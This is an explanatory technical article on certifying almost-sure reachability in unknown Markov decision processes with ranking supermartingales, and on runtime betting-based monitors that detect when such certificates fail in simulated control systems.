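*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves that samples alone are sometimes not enough to certify that a system reaches its target with probability 1, even when the system has only three states. Suppose a machine moves from its current state to the target with probability 0.001 per step and otherwise stays where it is. It reaches the target with probability 1, so a ranking supermartingale exists. But until someone observes the machine leaving, the data look exactly like data from a machine that never leaves, for which no certificate exists.

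If the transition has a one in a thousand chance at each step in the stuck state, seeing it with 95% probability takes at least ln 0.05/ln 0.999, or 2,995, steps in that state. If the chance is one in a million, it takes about three million. Since the chance is unknown, no sample size fixed in advance is enough for all three-state systems. For the same reason, no such sample size is enough to check a certificate that someone else proposes.

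A known lower limit on all non-zero transition probabilities removes the obstacle. One can then estimate the transition probabilities, calculate the expected time to reach the target in the learned model, and use this time as the certificate V. The limit has to come from knowledge of the machine, because one cannot infer it from the data. No such limit exists for Gaussian noise, because each individual next state has probability 0.

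The certificate then has to survive the errors in the learned model. Let η be the sum of all errors in the transition probabilities, B the largest value of V, and ε′ the smallest expected fall of V per step in the learned model. Akshay and colleagues prove that V is a ranking supermartingale for the real system if

η < ε′/B.

This is often far stricter than necessary. In the running example, V(x) = x has ε′ = 0.2 and B = 10, so η must be below 0.02. An error of Δ in the chance of a rise changes two probabilities at each of nine states, so the theorem allows Δ only up to about 0.001, but V still falls on average as long as Δ is below 0.1. The proof multiplies the total error by the largest value of V anywhere, even though a single step can change V by only 1.

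The experiments also show that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary. Akshay and colleagues computed certificates for seven small models and then changed the transition probabilities. The condition failed for three models, but all seven certificates remained valid. In a model with 100 states, one rare transition raised B to 10,667, so the condition could not be met, though V still fell by at least 0.958 per step.

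Each test changed its model in one particular way, but the theorem must hold for the worst possible change. One of the three models has a bottleneck that the system crosses with probability 0.01 per step, and the total error in its test was 0.02. An error of that size is just enough to remove the crossing, and the system would then never reach its target. The theorem therefore correctly gives no guarantee in that case, even though the certificate remained valid under the change tested.

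### Monitoring a certificate while the system runs

Samples collected before deployment do not reflect later wear on a motor. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore test the certificate while the system runs. Their monitoring program reads the sequence of states and raises an alarm when the evidence against the expected-decrease condition is strong enough. It needs no model of the real system's behavior except a limit on how far V can fall in one step.

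A rise in V is not enough for an alarm, because the condition concerns only the average change. The monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets that V will rise by more than the certificate allows:

1. Before each step, choose a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past observations. Also fix a number B large enough that the quantity D in the next line cannot fall below −B.

2. After the step, calculate D = V(x′) − V(x) − l(x), where l(x) is the allowed average change at x. The score is W = D/B, which is at least −1.

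3. Multiply the current wealth, which starts at 1, by 1 + λW.

4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/δ.

If the expected-decrease condition holds, the score is at most 0 on average, whatever has happened before, so no choice of stakes can make the wealth grow on average. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale. It starts at 1 and is never negative, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20.

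An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level does not have this property, because its error rate applies to a single test run at a time chosen in advance. Someone who repeats the test after every step and stops at the first significant result will almost surely get a false alarm eventually.

In the running example with V(i) = 1.5ⁱ, a rise increases V by half and a fall reduces it by a third. Taking B = V/3 gives a score of 1.5 for a rise and −1 for a fall. The average score is 0 if the chance of a rise is 0.40, and 0.05 if the chance is 0.42. With a chance of 0.42, the best stake is 1/30, which multiplies the wealth by 1.05 after a rise and by 0.967 after a fall. The wealth then grows by about 0.08% per step and takes roughly 3,600 steps to reach 20.

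A run lasts 14.5 steps on average, so the monitor would have to carry its wealth across about 250 runs. About 17 of those runs would end in failure, and the certificate allows for nearly 15, so the failures alone are weak evidence against it. A similar betting test that counted only failures would need more than 4,000 runs to show that the failure rate exceeds 0.0585. The monitor needs fewer runs because it uses data from every step.

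The certified bound can still hold after an alarm. If the chance of a rise is 0.41, the expected-decrease condition fails and the monitor will eventually detect it, but the failure probability is still below 0.0585 because the original bound had some slack.

### Choosing the stakes

The best stake is not known in advance, so the monitor estimates it from past scores. One strategy picks the stake that would have made the wealth grow fastest on those scores. Giacobbe and colleagues compare three ways of weighting the scores. The uniform monitor weights all stored scores equally, the temporal monitor gives more weight to recent ones, and the spatial monitor gives more weight to scores from states close to the current one.

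The weighting matters because a fault often affects only part of the state space. In a simulated building whose heating had lost 8% of its power, the condition failed at about a quarter of the observed states, but the average score over the whole run was negative. A monitor that averages over all observed states would therefore not bet. The spatial monitor can limit its bets to times when the temperature returns to a range where earlier scores were high.

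Several strategies can run side by side, each with a share of the starting wealth. The monitor also keeps some wealth in reserve to start new accounts later, so that losses from a long healthy period do not delay the detection of a new fault. The limit on false alarms is unchanged because every stake still depends only on the past. Dividing the wealth does slow detection somewhat, since a strategy that starts with a fifth of it must grow five times as much to trigger an alarm by itself.

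The choice of B also affects how quickly the monitor gathers evidence. Suppose the robot from the first section is at the steepest point of a slope, where it slips back half the time and makes no progress on average. The certificate requires its distance to shrink by 0.005 per step. If the monitor uses the fact that no step is longer than 0.01, the best stake brings the wealth to 20 in about 21 steps at that point. If it uses only the fact that the distance cannot become negative, B has to be about 5, and the wealth takes about 3,000 steps to reach 20. But a tight B relies on the model. If the real robot can jump forward farther than B allows, the wealth could become negative and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

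### Results of the monitoring tests

The tests used simulated systems with deliberate faults, with 50 runs per setting and δ = 0.05. The table gives the average percentage of runs that raised an alarm.

| Systems | Settings | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic processes | 18 | 62.2% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Control systems | 18 | 29.7% | 28.2% | 83.8% |
| Neural controllers and certificates | 48 | 10.7% | 10.8% | 43.1% |

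The control results are the most informative because Giacobbe and colleagues could calculate exactly where the condition failed. The systems were a heated building, a pair of water tanks, and a linear system with a standard feedback controller.

| Fault | Observations that violate the condition | Alarms in 50 runs: uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% less heating | 24.9% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
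| Building, 12% less heating | 37.6% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, bursts of inflow at 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, bursts of inflow at 45% of steps | 11.0% | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear system, 5% less feedback | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear system, 20% less feedback | 100% | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The spatial monitor's large advantage comes from the building and the tanks, where the faults are local. In the linear system, the condition fails everywhere, so looking at nearby states does not help. With 5% less feedback, every monitor missed the fault in most runs. The average score was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from noise within 32,768 observations.

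No single weighting was best in every test. When a synthetic process became faulty only after a long healthy period, a temporal monitor with a medium-length memory typically raised the alarm after 575 observations, compared with 3,204 for the uniform monitor. The spatial monitor did better on a local fault that the system met repeatedly on a circular path, with a typical delay of 640 observations against 2,360.

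The neural results are harder to interpret. They use 16 pairs of controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues, whose original runs were too short to monitor. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore slowed the systems' motion by a factor of 20, reduced the noise, and in several cases weakened the controller. Nobody has verified that the certificates hold for these altered systems, even without a fault. The 43.1% is therefore an alarm rate, not a detection rate, because the alterations may have caused some alarms and some runs without an alarm may have contained no violation. In the settings without an added fault, fewer than half the runs set off any monitor.

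### What silence means

The bound δ applies only to false alarms. It does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a real fault, so the absence of an alarm does not give 95% confidence that the certificate is valid.

Silence can still rule out large and lasting violations. Suppose that every score is at most 1 and averages at least ε over N steps in a row, and that a strategy with starting wealth ρ always stakes ε/2. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the alarm sounds within those steps with probability at least 1 − γ if

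N ≥ (8/ε²)·ln(1/(δργ)).

With ρ = 1, δ = γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is about 19,200 steps. If such a monitor has not raised an alarm by then, a violation of size ε throughout the period is unlikely. For ε = 0.01, the required time rises to about 480,000 steps because it grows as 1/ε².

The evidence also covers only the states that the system has visited. If the condition fails in a region of the state space that the robot enters once a year, a year without alarms provides almost no evidence about that region. Monitors can also miss a short fault. In one recorded run, a synthetic process was faulty for 256 of 32,768 steps, and none of the six monitors shown raised an alarm.

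### Physical systems

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the monitor only in simulation. Žikelić and colleagues, Badings and colleagues, and Zhi and colleagues also used simulated systems, so their experiments provide no evidence of how well neural certificates transfer to real machines.

Sensor error is an obstacle to such a test because the monitor's guarantee assumes that it observes the true state. In the building tests where the controller misread the temperature, the monitor received the correct value. Suppose instead that each reading of V contains a random error. After a reading that happens to be too low, the next one will tend to be higher, so the score is positive on average even if the certificate is valid. A monitor that learns this pattern can increase its wealth and raise a false alarm. On a real machine, the monitor would need more accurate sensors than the controller, or each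 score would need an allowance for measurement error.

The amount of data needed is less of a problem. At 50 control steps per second, the 3,600 steps that expose the faulty model in the running example would take 72 seconds.
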